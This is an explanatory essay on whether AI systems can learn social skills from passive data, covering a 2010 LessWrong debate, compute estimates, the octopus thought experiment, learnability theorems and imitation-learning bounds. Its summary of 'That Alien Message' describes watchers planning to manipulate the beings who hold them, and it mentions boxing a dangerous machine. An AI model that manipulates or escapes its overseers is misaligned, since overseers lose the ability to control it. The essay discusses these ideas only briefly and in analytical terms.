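# Can machines learn social skills from internet data alone? Observation, feedback, innate ability and the body

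## What is the dispute about learning social skills from data alone?

Social skill is the ability to understand people and respond to them well. Humans acquire it over years of living among other people, who react to what they say and do. Today's AI systems get most of their information about people from large amounts of text, images and video that humans made for one another. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how much social skill a system can learn from this data. Some hold that a system able to predict human behaviour well enough needs no practice in dealing with people. Others hold that social skill depends on feedback from other people, on abilities that humans are born with, or on having a body.

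The distinction between passive data and interactive feedback divides the two camps. Passive data are text, video or other recordings that stay the same whatever the learner does, such as the transcript of a quarrel. Interactive feedback is a response from the world or another person to what the learner does, such as an angry reply to something the learner has just said.

### An exchange from 2010

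In 2010 the dispute came up on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, over the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's plan to build a toddler-like AI. The system would start with a small child's abilities, have a robotic or virtual body, and learn the rest from experience and teaching. Alan Turing had suggested educating a machine like a child sixty years earlier. Goertzel estimated that the project would cost about $25 million over five years. The system would not learn from data alone, because engineers would supply its starting abilities and human teachers, responding to what it did, would supply much of the rest.

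One commenter saw no point in aiming for a toddler-level machine. The commenter argued that anyone who understood how to make an intelligent system could aim well above human level from the start, and that a working design should need at most five minutes to process enough rich sensory data to become an adult.

Another commenter replied that the design might need to do more than "chew on static data". It might have to try its first guesses at behaviour on beings that were already intelligent and refine them based on the reactions, as children do. At first, the only such beings would be living humans, who are slow.

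The first commenter suspected a confusion between being intelligent and learning a particular subject, and argued that programmers who knew what the child was going to learn could simply write it in. Language models have since weakened that argument. Their developers did not write in a grasp of manners by hand or know the relevant patterns, because the models learned them from text during training. But this also supports the idea behind the commenter's original question, since it shows that a machine can learn a lot by processing stored data quickly.

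### How much computation is a childhood?

The second commenter put numbers on the five minutes. Suppose that a human needs about 0.2 billion seconds of dealing with the surroundings to reach a semi-adult level. That is a little over six years around the clock, or between nine and ten years of sixteen-hour days. Suppose also, following an estimate by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that a computer must perform 10¹⁶ operations a second to do the work of a human brain. A childhood then comes to

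2 × 10⁸ seconds × 10¹⁶ operations per second = 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Doing that in five minutes takes about 6.7 × 10²¹ operations a second, which the commenter rounded up to 10²². The commenter estimated that the fastest computers of the time managed around 10¹⁵, which made them several million times too slow. The first commenter offered to accept five weeks instead. That is about 10,000 times as long and lowers the requirement to about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, a few hundred times what the machines of 2010 could do. The commenter guessed that better choices about what to remember and what to forget might cut the requirement by another factor of ten.

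Developers have since used far more computation on a single model than the commenter's figure for one childhood. In December 2026 Our World in Data, using figures from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, gave the highest estimate for any notable model as about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is about 470 childhoods. Epoch AI had previously listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 250 childhoods.

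These estimates have wide margins of error. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch sorts its figures into three grades of confidence, with 90% ranges of 3, 10 or 31 times in either direction. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra were 31 times too high, the corrected figure would still equal about fifteen childhoods. The real record may also be higher, because about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure.

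Five minutes is still out of reach, though not by much. Epoch AI projected that from July 2026 Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A November report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still ranks the site as the world's largest. One H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so at full speed Colossus 2 would take about half an hour to perform 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch expects to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, would take about nine minutes. Both would take longer in practice, because no training run keeps every chip busy.

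The comparison does not show that GPT-6 Astra has had the equivalent of 470 childhoods, because Kurzweil's figure is one guess among many about the brain, and an operation on a chip need not correspond to anything a neuron does. But if a machine that has studied only recordings turns out to be socially inept, too little computation is no longer the obvious explanation. More likely causes are the data, the design, or the lack of anyone to talk to.

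The second commenter also mentioned a similar calculation for the data, but did not work it out. By a common estimate, the human senses take in about a billion bits a second. Over 0.2 billion seconds that makes 2 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 25,000 terabytes, so fitting a childhood into five minutes would mean reading more than 80 terabytes every second. Much of this data is surely redundant, but text leaves out nearly all of it. The essay *Ultra Instinct* (2025) argues that the internet still holds a great deal that models have not learned because text made it hard to see. On this view, there is more to learn from slowing down a video of something fast or speeding up a video of a growing plant. Much of social life also happens very quickly or very slowly, from a flicker of annoyance to a friendship that cools over a year. If the essay is right, the supply of passive data about people is not close to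 running out.

### How a language model learns

GPT-6 Astra did not learn from recordings alone, so its 470 childhoods' worth of data is not a clean test of either side's view. Developers train language models in stages, only some of which involve feedback.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge stored collection of text. Tokens are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did follow. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and 0.05 gives 3.0. The program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this on more text.

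The basic case for learning social skills from passive data is that whatever helps a person respond well also helps a model predict how people respond, so training on prediction alone should eventually produce it. For example, a woman in a story might unwrap a scarf identical to one she already owns while the friend who chose it looks on. A good prediction of her next words gives some weight to a polite fib. To make that prediction, a model needs something that functions like knowing what people say about unwanted gifts and keeping track of what the friend doesn't know. The stories, letters and arguments on the internet provide many more social situations to learn from.

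The penalty is not interactive, though it may look like feedback. The woman's reply was written before the model guessed and stays the same whatever the guess is, so nothing the model produces can offend the friend in the story.

A model can turn predictions into actions through imitation learning, which means learning to act by copying recorded behaviour. A pretrained model that continues a conversation with a likely next line is already imitating the people in its data. Developers can improve the imitation by training the model further on example conversations written by skilled people. These examples are still passive data, even if they are carefully chosen.

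In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For a language model, an action is usually an answer. The model produces several answers, each is scored, and the training program raises the probability of answers like the high-scoring ones. This feedback is interactive because the scores depend on what the model did, but it doesn't always come from people. The score may come from a human rater, from a second model that predicts what raters would prefer, or from a program that checks whether code runs, which provides little training in tact.

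The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes reinforcement learning as a very poor way to learn something complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. This fits how developers train models, first on recordings and then with trial and error. The later training, called post-training, uses examples, ratings or rewards to shape a model's answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The total of 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations covers both pretraining and later fine-tuning, but doesn't show how much each stage used. The split matters because developers can enlarge one stage without the other. When Epoch AI explained why GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, it treated scaling post-training as a separate problem that OpenAI had not yet solved.

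The purest test of the claim that social skills can be learned from data alone would be a boxed system, which can study stored data but cannot act on the outside world. Writers on AI risk usually discuss boxes as a way of containing a dangerous machine. For social skill, what matters is what the system could learn about people, not whether the box would hold. The closest thing to a boxed learner that developers routinely produce is a language model fresh from pretraining. It has been trained on a great deal of text but has not yet received a reply from anyone.

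### The speed of people

Learning from human feedback takes extra time because the system must wait for people to respond. A machine may process an hour of recorded conversation in seconds, but an hour of live conversation takes an hour. Chips and data limit the speed of both kinds of learning. Buying more chips can speed up learning from stored data, but it doesn't shorten the wait for people.

A system could accumulate contact time faster by learning from many people at once. An OpenCog document (OpenCog was the software behind Goertzel's plan) described many initially identical copies of one system, each learning from a different human teacher, that might later be merged. On the 2010 figures, a million people talking to a million copies would supply 0.2 billion seconds of contact in 200 seconds. If contact time is all that counts, the five-minute childhood looks feasible after all.

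The amount of contact probably isn't all that matters. A million first conversations give a system breadth, but they do little to teach lessons that depend on a long series of exchanges with one person. If someone takes a month to forgive an insult, a learner has to wait that month to see how its apology turned out, however many other people it talks to meanwhile. The second commenter suggested another way to avoid the delay, which was to let learners practise at machine speed on adult-level AIs once those existed. But the learners would then not be practising with humans, and it is far from obvious that what works on a machine works on a person.

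### Three claims that people run together

"You can't learn that from a book" may mean that a learner needs feedback, innate human capacities, or a body. People who argue against learning from data alone often switch between these three claims without saying so, but the evidence for each is different.

The claim about feedback is that no quantity of recordings is enough, because the learner has to act and see what response it gets. The second commenter raised this possibility in 2010. The claim about innate capacities concerns what the learner starts with. An innate capacity is an ability, preference or drive that develops without having to be learned from experience of the thing it concerns. Candidates include a pull towards faces and a wish for company. The same commenter touched on this too, remarking that genes build a brain before birth with little help from the senses, and that the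 long work of learning comes afterwards. The claim about the body is that understanding people requires embodiment, which means having a physical or simulated body through which the learner senses and acts.

The claims that social learning requires feedback, innate abilities or a body are separate, and each could be true without the others. A chatbot that learns from ratings of its answers gets feedback but has no body. Footage from a camera on a toddler's head is recorded from a moving body, but a system that studies the footage can't move and gets no reply. An engineer could build a preference for faces into a program that only watches films. So if ratings improve a chatbot's manners, that is evidence about feedback but not about bodies. An emulated human brain raised on recordings would separate the claims more clearly than any child could, because it would have the innate abilities but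 no one to interact with.

The questions of feedback and innate drives are connected, because a reaction can teach only if something makes it count as good or bad for the learner. In a later forum debate, one participant imagined raising a rock in a loving human family and said it would just sit there. Innate drives presumably help make reactions good or bad for a child, while developers do this for a language model when they decide what to reward. Someone can therefore think that feedback is necessary and specifically human drives are not, but they must still explain what replaces those drives. It is not obvious that copying others could, since a child says "I'm hungry" when the child is hungry, not whenever people in such situations tend to say it.

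"Necessary" is also ambiguous. It can mean that no learner could manage without the thing, or only that learning without it would be slow, expensive or patchy. A single socially competent boxed system would refute the strict claim that feedback is necessary, but not the milder claim that a few thousand real conversations teach more than another library of text.

### Five parts of social skill

The answer may also differ between parts of social skill. For example, a guest might be at a dinner whose host lost a job the week before.

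The guest needs to know norms, such as not asking what the wine cost. Etiquette guides state these rules, novels show people breaking them, and forum users argue about them at length. So if machines can learn any part of social skill from passive data alone, they should be able to learn norms.

The guest also has to work out what others believe, want and feel, including when their beliefs are false. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Suppose the host thinks nobody at the table has heard about the job, but the guest has. To make sense of the host's cheerful talk about work, the guest must reason from the host's belief while knowing it is false. Stories are full of such situations, but they are easier to follow on the page than to notice in person.

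Taking part in a conversation is a further skill. A learner has to judge when to speak, whether to answer a question or the worry behind it, and how to recover after being misunderstood. Transcripts show other people doing this, but they don't include the learner's own mistakes or how the people in the conversation will react to them.

Social skill also involves adapting to particular people. The host enjoys being teased, but the host's sister can't bear it. If neither appears in the training data, a learner can't get that fact from the data, however much there is. It might well learn from recordings how people generally find such things out, but it would still have to find out about the sister on the spot, from what others say about her or from her face after the first joke.

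Face-to-face interaction adds timing, gaze, tone and distance. For example, a host might glance at the clock, or pause half a second too long before saying that everything is fine. Text mostly omits these signals, but video keeps many of them. The claim that learning social skills requires a body is most plausible here and least plausible for norms. Live interaction is also an engineering problem, because a system can take as long as it likes over each frame of a film but has to keep up with people at the table. *Ultra Instinct* notes that real-time assistants need designs with very little delay, and that no existing method can compress the full stream of sensor data into tokens as fast as it arrives.

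## How much can a learner find out about people by observation alone?

The case for passive data starts from how little use people make of what they see. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the boldest version of it in *That Alien Message* (2008). Yudkowsky wrote that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still rate Newton's simpler theory as more likely.

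### Three frames of a falling apple

The essay supports this claim with a story in which the stars begin to flicker at one bit a second, delivering some four million bits over about a month and a half. More batches follow at ten-year intervals. A civilisation of very clever humans uses the signals to work out the physics of the senders' universe. They then start guessing at the senders' psychology and planning how to manipulate them.

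Yudkowsky accepts that data can teach only so much, but thinks the limit is very high. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so picking out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones takes at least twenty bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A single uncompressed frame from a cheap webcam, with 640 by 480 pixels at 24 bits each, contains more than seven million bits. However, a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about anything with which it is uncorrelated. These two restrictions matter more when learning about people than about objects such as apples.

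Even in the story, the humans do not get all their social knowledge by watching. They guess at the aliens' psychology from the pictures, but they keep learning about it after the aliens have taught them to signal back, and they don't persuade anyone until then.

In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, wrote a reply granting that a learner can get a great deal from the first frames. Two pictures of an apple that has turned slightly might be enough to suggest solid objects in three dimensions. But too many theories fit so little data. The apple may fall because masses attract each other, because the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. The first explanation requires a gigantic object off-screen, so a reasoner that favours simple explanations would rank it low.

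After 2,000 frames of a falling apple, more footage adds almost nothing. Filming two apples wouldn't help either, because the pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish needed special equipment that shut out the wind to measure the attraction between two balls. titotal also admitted that the pictures of an apple and some grass in the post were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

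Yudkowsky claims that the reasoner would think of general relativity, while titotal argues that it would have no good grounds for believing or using it. They could both be right, since they are partly arguing about different things. The relevant standard for social skill is titotal's. A guest who can list a thousand explanations for a host's forced cheerfulness, including the true one, still doesn't know what to say without good grounds for choosing among them.

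Silas Barta, a LessWrong commenter, objected instead to a real example that another commenter had offered in support of Yudkowsky's claim. The example was a program, built by a team at Cornell, that found laws of motion in data from simple mechanical devices. Barta pointed out how much the team had done for the program in advance. They gave it positions and velocities instead of video, chose heavy parts so that air resistance hardly mattered, and programmed it to look for quantities that stay constant. Barta compared this to giving a machine 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis and then acting surprised when it finds the ninetieth. Yudkowsky agreed that the demonstration was mostly rigged and did not support the claim about an ideal reasoner.

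### From three frames to billions of conversations

Billions of human conversations are a much better source than three frames of an apple, partly because they vary in relevant ways. People make the same request of a boss and of a friend, politely and rudely, and they record what happened. Writers also report what someone was privately thinking, whereas no film of an apple contains a statement of the law of gravity.

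Barta's objection partly becomes a point in favour of learning from text, because here the data was prepared by the people who wrote it, not by engineers. The word "sulking" sums up an afternoon of short answers and slammed doors, and a learner that meets the word in many stories learns that these things belong together.

Some of titotal's points still hold for internet-scale data. The billionth exchange about the weather adds little to the earlier ones, just as frame 2,001 of a video adds little to the first 2,000. People seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. A record of what followed a million apologies does not by itself show what the apologies caused.

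The restriction about uncorrelated bits also still applies, which is why text unrelated to the host's sister can't reveal whether she minds being teased. In Barta's terms, recordings might supply 89 of the 90 bits needed to deal with her, leaving the learner to find out the last one at dinner.

### Is predicting people harder than being one?

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that a model trained on human text can become cleverer than the people who wrote it, because predicting what a person will write can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, anyone with a calculator can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but a reader has to factor the product to predict the primes.

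The same asymmetry applies to people. A speaker asked for nonsense words can easily say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", but a predictor that has heard the first three words and gives "mongo" a probability of 20% must know an extraordinary amount about the speaker. In pretraining, a 20% guess receives a penalty of 1.6, compared with 10.8 for a blind guess among 50,000 tokens, and the penalty falls with every step towards such knowledge. Similarly, the woman who unwraps a scarf she already owns only has to be embarrassed, while the predictor has to work out from the outside that she will be and how she will hide it. If this argument is right, the goal of prediction does not limit a model's grasp of people to the human level.

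Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed about the limit but doubted that we can learn much about models that are far from perfect from the difficulty of perfect prediction. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player can easily win a third of the time while ignoring the encrypted message.

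Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking "in order to" predict what a human would say or "via" predicting it. In the scarf story, a model might work out for itself how the friend would take each possible reply, and use this to predict the woman's words. Or it might reproduce, step by step, the reasoning a thoughtful writer would put on the page, and reach a sensible conclusion for the same reasons the writer would. A model that relies on the second method has learned something useful, but its tact depends on the tact of the writers it learned from. The training penalty alone doesn't determine which method a model uses.

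Another reply, from the researcher Jan Kulveit, was that no real system has unlimited capacity, so it has to use its capacity where this improves prediction most. Kulveit divided human errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the same process that leads a person to make it. Predicting a random error is like predicting lottery numbers, so trying would waste capacity. On this view, a model will learn a lot about people in general, including how they commonly misunderstand each other, long before it learns why one speaker said "mongo".

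Kulveit added that human brains also learn partly by predicting their next sensory input. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives the example of addition. Children learn it partly because only addition lets them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but a child doing a sum isn't guessing the teacher's words. We therefore can't infer how a system thinks just from knowing that it learned by prediction.

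Direct evidence on how well people predict text should make both sides cautious. In two experiments on ordinary web text, *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people did worse than even small models such as GPT-2-large, both at naming the next token and at assigning probabilities. Yet nobody would have relied on a model of that kind for a social task such as comforting a friend. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models' greater general knowledge may account for some of their lead, and warns that a good next-token predictor may still plan badly.

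A commenter on Yudkowsky's post offered the further explanation that training gives every token equal weight. Predicting "capital" after "the" counts as much as predicting a word that could end a friendship. A model can therefore gain a large lead on easy words while missing the few that matter socially. Average skill at prediction is weak evidence of social skill unless the model also predicts those few words well.

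A model that predicts people well also needs a way to aim for good outcomes, because people often handle each other badly. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, titotal argued that a model trained on human chess games would learn to play like a human and lose to a dedicated chess program. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often give the outcome first. A model trained on games labelled with the winner can be asked to continue a game that White wins. Similarly, an article might open by saying that a couple saved their marriage, then report the conversation that saved it. Such texts give a passive learner some way to aim for success, although couples who write these articles may differ from couples who don't.

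### An octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system cannot learn what language means from text alone, however good its predictions are. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them. On their account, understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it, and a system trained only on text has no access to those intents.

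In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. It learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which had followed similar messages before. Finally, a bear attacks the islander, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus must fail here. When they gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with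 this!"

Bender and Koller concede that the octopus can manage small talk, because the function of small talk is mainly social. This is a large concession if the question is social skill. They add that the islander does all the work of making sense of the octopus's replies. But people also do much of this work for each other, and a guest who can keep up a pleasant conversation has a real social skill.

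The argument also combines two of the claims about what recordings lack. The first is that the octopus has no contact with coconuts or bears. The second, which is about feedback, is that it cannot test its guesses about what the islanders intend. A camera on the beach would fix only the first problem.

Today's chatbots handle the bear much better than GPT-2 did, giving usable advice such as not to run. The most likely reason for the improvement is that the internet contains a great deal about bears, while two islanders' chatter contains almost nothing. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) also cites an experiment in which a model passed the Turing test, meaning that people chatting with it in writing could not reliably tell it from a human. A system that can combine what it has read doesn't need a memorised reply for each new situation. This is an objection to Bender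 and Koller's argument that the amount of text is irrelevant because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies.

These chatbots have learned from more than text. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that, by 2024, the question of what a model could do if trained only to predict human text had become academic.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning lies largely in how its concept relates to other concepts, rather than in the things the word refers to. People know what a postage stamp is without ever having considered stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or scented stamps used by intelligent ants. They know the role a stamp plays, which is that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets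 delivered. Text preserves many of these relations because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare recovering the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered much of the structure of colour space, that is, which colours are close to which.

They accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut" and couldn't pick one out. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that it might be able to learn even this part. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, and researchers can map these onto the lists that vision models produce for images. An octopus with senses of its own could try many ways of matching the islanders' words to its own experience until the two structures lined up.

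This account fits many social concepts better than it fits coconuts. Nobody can point at a promise, and to know what one is, a learner has to know who owes what to whom and what people think of those who break their word. Text covers both at length. To understand annoyance, a learner also has to connect the word with a look or a pause that text leaves out. Piantadosi and Hill wrote in 2022 that models also lacked the ability to simulate situations in which their own behaviour affects their surroundings, and knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words. Both are central to dealing with people.

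*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the field "remains deeply divided" on whether models understand language. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the answer depends on which theory of meaning one adopts. The dispute about social skill can be addressed without settling that question, because the islander needs good advice about the bear whether or not the sender understands it.

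### Learning from correct examples alone

Two mathematical results make part of this dispute precise. In 1967 Mark Gold proved that a learner that receives only correct examples of a language can't, in general, work out which language it is. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's set-up and proved that the learner can still learn to produce new correct examples of the language.

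In this set-up a language is a set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences. The learner has a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite and is guaranteed to include the true one. An adversary presents the strings of the true language one at a time, in any order, as long as each appears eventually. The learner guesses at each step and gets no feedback, but from some step onwards every guess must be right. Gold's learner has to name the true language, while Kleinberg and Mullainathan's only has to produce a valid string that it has not yet seen.

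Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain both results with sequences of whole numbers, and a simplified version of their example can be applied to manners. Suppose every remark has a politeness level, which can be any whole number, including negative ones. Each household either accepts all remarks at or above some minimum level or accepts every remark. A newcomer has to work out a household's rule by hearing only remarks that the household accepts.

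The newcomer hears remarks at levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. At some point the newcomer must guess that the minimum is 0, since that may be the rule and the remarks may continue this way for ever. The adversary then presents a remark at level −1 and continues upwards from 4. The newcomer must eventually guess −1, and the adversary then presents −2. If this goes on for ever, every level appears, so the true rule is that every level is allowed, but the newcomer has guessed a wrong minimum infinitely often. Every method the newcomer could use therefore fails for some household and some order of remarks.

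Saying something acceptable is easy by comparison. The newcomer only has to be one level more polite than the politest remark so far. Every rule that allows that remark also allows the new one, so the newcomer speaks acceptably from the first attempt without ever knowing the rule.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for any list of infinite languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The obvious method is to pick the first candidate that fits the examples and keep it until an example contradicts it. This fails if the candidate is too broad, because correct examples will never contradict it. Their method, in outline, moves towards narrower candidates:

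1. At step *t*, the learner takes the first *t* candidates and discards any that lack one of the examples.
2. It marks each remaining candidate that lies entirely inside all the remaining ones before it on the list.
3. It produces a new string from the last candidate it marked.

Any candidate that comes before the true language on the list and doesn't contain it lacks at least one true string. That string eventually appears, and the learner eliminates the candidate. Once all such candidates are gone and the learner has reached the true language on the list, it always marks the true language. Anything it marks further down the list lies inside the true language, so the strings it produces are valid.

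A newcomer who is always more polite than everyone they have observed never gives offence, but soon seems stiff and misses much of the range of acceptable behaviour. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a tension in language generation between producing only valid strings and covering the full range of them. They see a similar pattern in people who join a new community, speak too adventurously at first, and grow more conservative over the years.

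Gold's theorem is weaker evidence against passive data than it may seem, because recordings also contain incorrect examples. In a novel, a guest may ask what the wine cost and everyone at the table may fall silent. If the newcomer overhears someone being told off for a remark at level −5, there must be a minimum above −5, and guessing the lowest acceptable level heard so far will eventually be right. This strategy also works without such a reprimand if the newcomer knows from the start that no household has a minimum below −10, and switches to guessing "anything goes" on hearing an acceptable remark below that level. Johnson (2004) describes a similar argument that children must have an innate ability that narrows down the possible languages if nobody shows them what is incorrect, and notes that people disagree about what Gold's theorem shows.

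In both theorems, a string is either in the language or not, whoever hears it, so neither covers how to choose the right sentence for a particular listener. "Cool idea, great job!" is grammatical English but a bad reply to someone being chased by a bear. The theorems also guarantee only that the learner will eventually succeed, and it may never know when it has.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also study a setting closer to conversation, in which the learner must continue a prompt into a valid string. Their positive result still holds if every candidate language allows infinitely many continuations of each prompt. But no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee a valid answer, even with only two candidates. Suppose both languages contain every string beginning with *a*, but strings beginning with *b* must have odd length in one language and even length in the other. An adversary can show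 the learner any number of strings beginning with *a* and then ask it to continue *b*, and the learner can only guess which length is valid. The octopus is in much the same position when it receives its first message about a bear after years of small talk.

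## What does acting supply that observation cannot?

A learner that has seen only strings beginning with *a* cannot tell which of two languages it is learning. If it can act, it can find out by producing one odd-length string beginning with *b* and seeing whether anyone objects. A learner that only observes has to wait until somebody else tries such a string.

Acting lets a learner choose what to find out, helps it tell causes from things that merely occur together, and exposes it to the results of its own mistakes. A learner that only observes still gets part of each advantage from recordings, because they show other people acting.

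### Do apologies work?

Suppose a learner has records of 1,000 quarrels that show only whether one person apologised and whether the other forgave. Half the quarrels were mild and half were serious. People apologise more readily for small things, so someone apologised in 400 of the mild quarrels but only 100 of the serious ones. Mild quarrels end in forgiveness 90% of the time and serious ones 30% of the time, whether or not anyone apologises.

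| | Apology | No apology |
|---|---|---|
| Mild quarrels | 360 of 400 forgiven | 90 of 100 forgiven |
| Serious quarrels | 30 of 100 forgiven | 120 of 400 forgiven |
| All quarrels | 390 of 500 forgiven (78%) | 210 of 500 forgiven (42%) |

An apology does not change the chance of forgiveness here, but it seems to nearly double it in the bottom row, which is the only row the learner sees. Severity is a confounder, meaning that it influences both whether someone apologizes and whether they are forgiven. A million more records of the same kind would give the same two percentages.

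The 78% figure is correct as a prediction, because if someone else has apologised, the quarrel was probably mild and forgiveness is likely. A learner goes wrong only if it uses the figure to decide what to do.

A learner that has its own quarrels could toss a coin after each one to decide whether to apologise. The quarrels with an apology and those without would then each include about as many mild cases as serious ones, and about 60% of each group would end in forgiveness. However, the experiment requires real quarrels, and it denies half of the injured people an apology so that the groups can be compared.

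The experiment is often unnecessary because novels and letters usually mention what people fought about, which shows how serious the quarrel was. A learner can then compare only mild quarrels and find the same 90% rate with and without an apology. This works only if the text records everything relevant. People may also apologise more readily to someone they expect to forgive them, and they seldom write that expectation down.

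Text also contains other people's experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether a system could learn to experiment just by studying recordings of an expert experimenting. Their simplest task had five variables, A to E, which affected one another differently in each episode. The expert set each variable in turn, observed what changed, then used the results to raise one chosen variable as high as possible. A neural network learned to predict the expert's actions and received no other training.

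In the training recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, identified the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than those of simple rules such as following correlations or repeating the action that had produced the highest value.

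Explanations also helped in a harder task, in which the system had to pick up the odd one out among several objects. In one version, the rewarded object in the training data was always unique in shape, colour and texture, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape, and those that learned explanations mentioning texture chose by texture. A learner could similarly use a sentence such as "she forgave him because he finally admitted it" to work out why someone was forgiven, which a tally of apologies can't show. But the networks followed whichever explanation they had received, and people are often wrong about why they were forgiven.

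Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that had only been pretrained. After four worked examples, it could apply the experimental strategy to a feature that had not been the right answer in any of them, provided the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results weaken the claim that passive data can teach only correlations. But the networks still needed to act, because they had to run their own experiments when tested, and a follow-up found that only watching at that stage was not enough. The systems were also small and had no feedback loops, unlike a quarrel, in which each reaction provokes the next.

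### Recovering from one's own mistakes

A system that learns by imitation can make mistakes that lead to situations its examples hardly cover, a weakness that appears only once it starts to act. Skilled hosts, for example, cause few awkward silences, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to end one. If a system trained on those recordings makes a clumsy remark and causes a silence, it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the examples it learned from.

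*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier bound by Ross and Bagnell on how bad this can get. Suppose a copier departs from the expert with probability ε at each step, measured in situations that the expert gets into. A task has T steps, each with a penalty of at most 1. The copier's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as εT². With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, the highest total possible. The bound therefore gives no guarantee over 100 steps for a copier that is right 99% of the time in the expert's situations.

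The bound describes the worst case, but a simple example shows how errors accumulate. A copier with a 1% chance of slipping at each of 100 steps gets one step wrong on average if it recovers immediately from every slip. If it never recovers from its first slip, it gets about 37 steps wrong on average, even though it has a 37% chance of completing all 100 correctly.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". A system first learns from recordings of the expert. It then acts for itself, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation the system reached. The system adds these answers to its examples, trains again and repeats the process. For someone learning manners, this would be like having a tactful friend go over every dinner afterwards and suggest what they could have said at each point, including in situations the friend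 would never have got into.

DAgger's bound is uεT plus a constant, where ε is now measured in situations that the learner itself gets into, and u is the most harm one wrong step can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With the same numbers and u = 1, the first term is 1 instead of 100. But the improvement depends on whether the expert can recover from the mistake. A joke that falls flat does little harm if the next remark is a good one. Giving away someone's secret may spoil everything that follows, in which case u is close to T and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the copier's.

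*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that under some conditions plain copying does as well as interactive methods. The copier must train with a logarithmic penalty, as language models do in pretraining, and use the same parameters at every step. It must also be able, in principle, to represent the expert's behavior exactly. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the gap between the copier's performance and the expert's then grows only in proportion to T, and no interactive method can improve on this without further assumptions.

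Foster and colleagues' argument concerns the chance that the copier departs from the expert anywhere in a whole conversation. Until the first departure, both have gone through the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. If it is 1%, the copier is expected to make at most one more mistake than the expert over 100 steps, because 1% of 100 is 1. The older bound assumed only that the chance was 1% at each step, which is much weaker. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, the number of recordings needed to reach 1% for the whole conversation does not increase with its length. If the expert's behaviour varies, the copier generally needs more recordings, but an interactive learner can't avoid this either.

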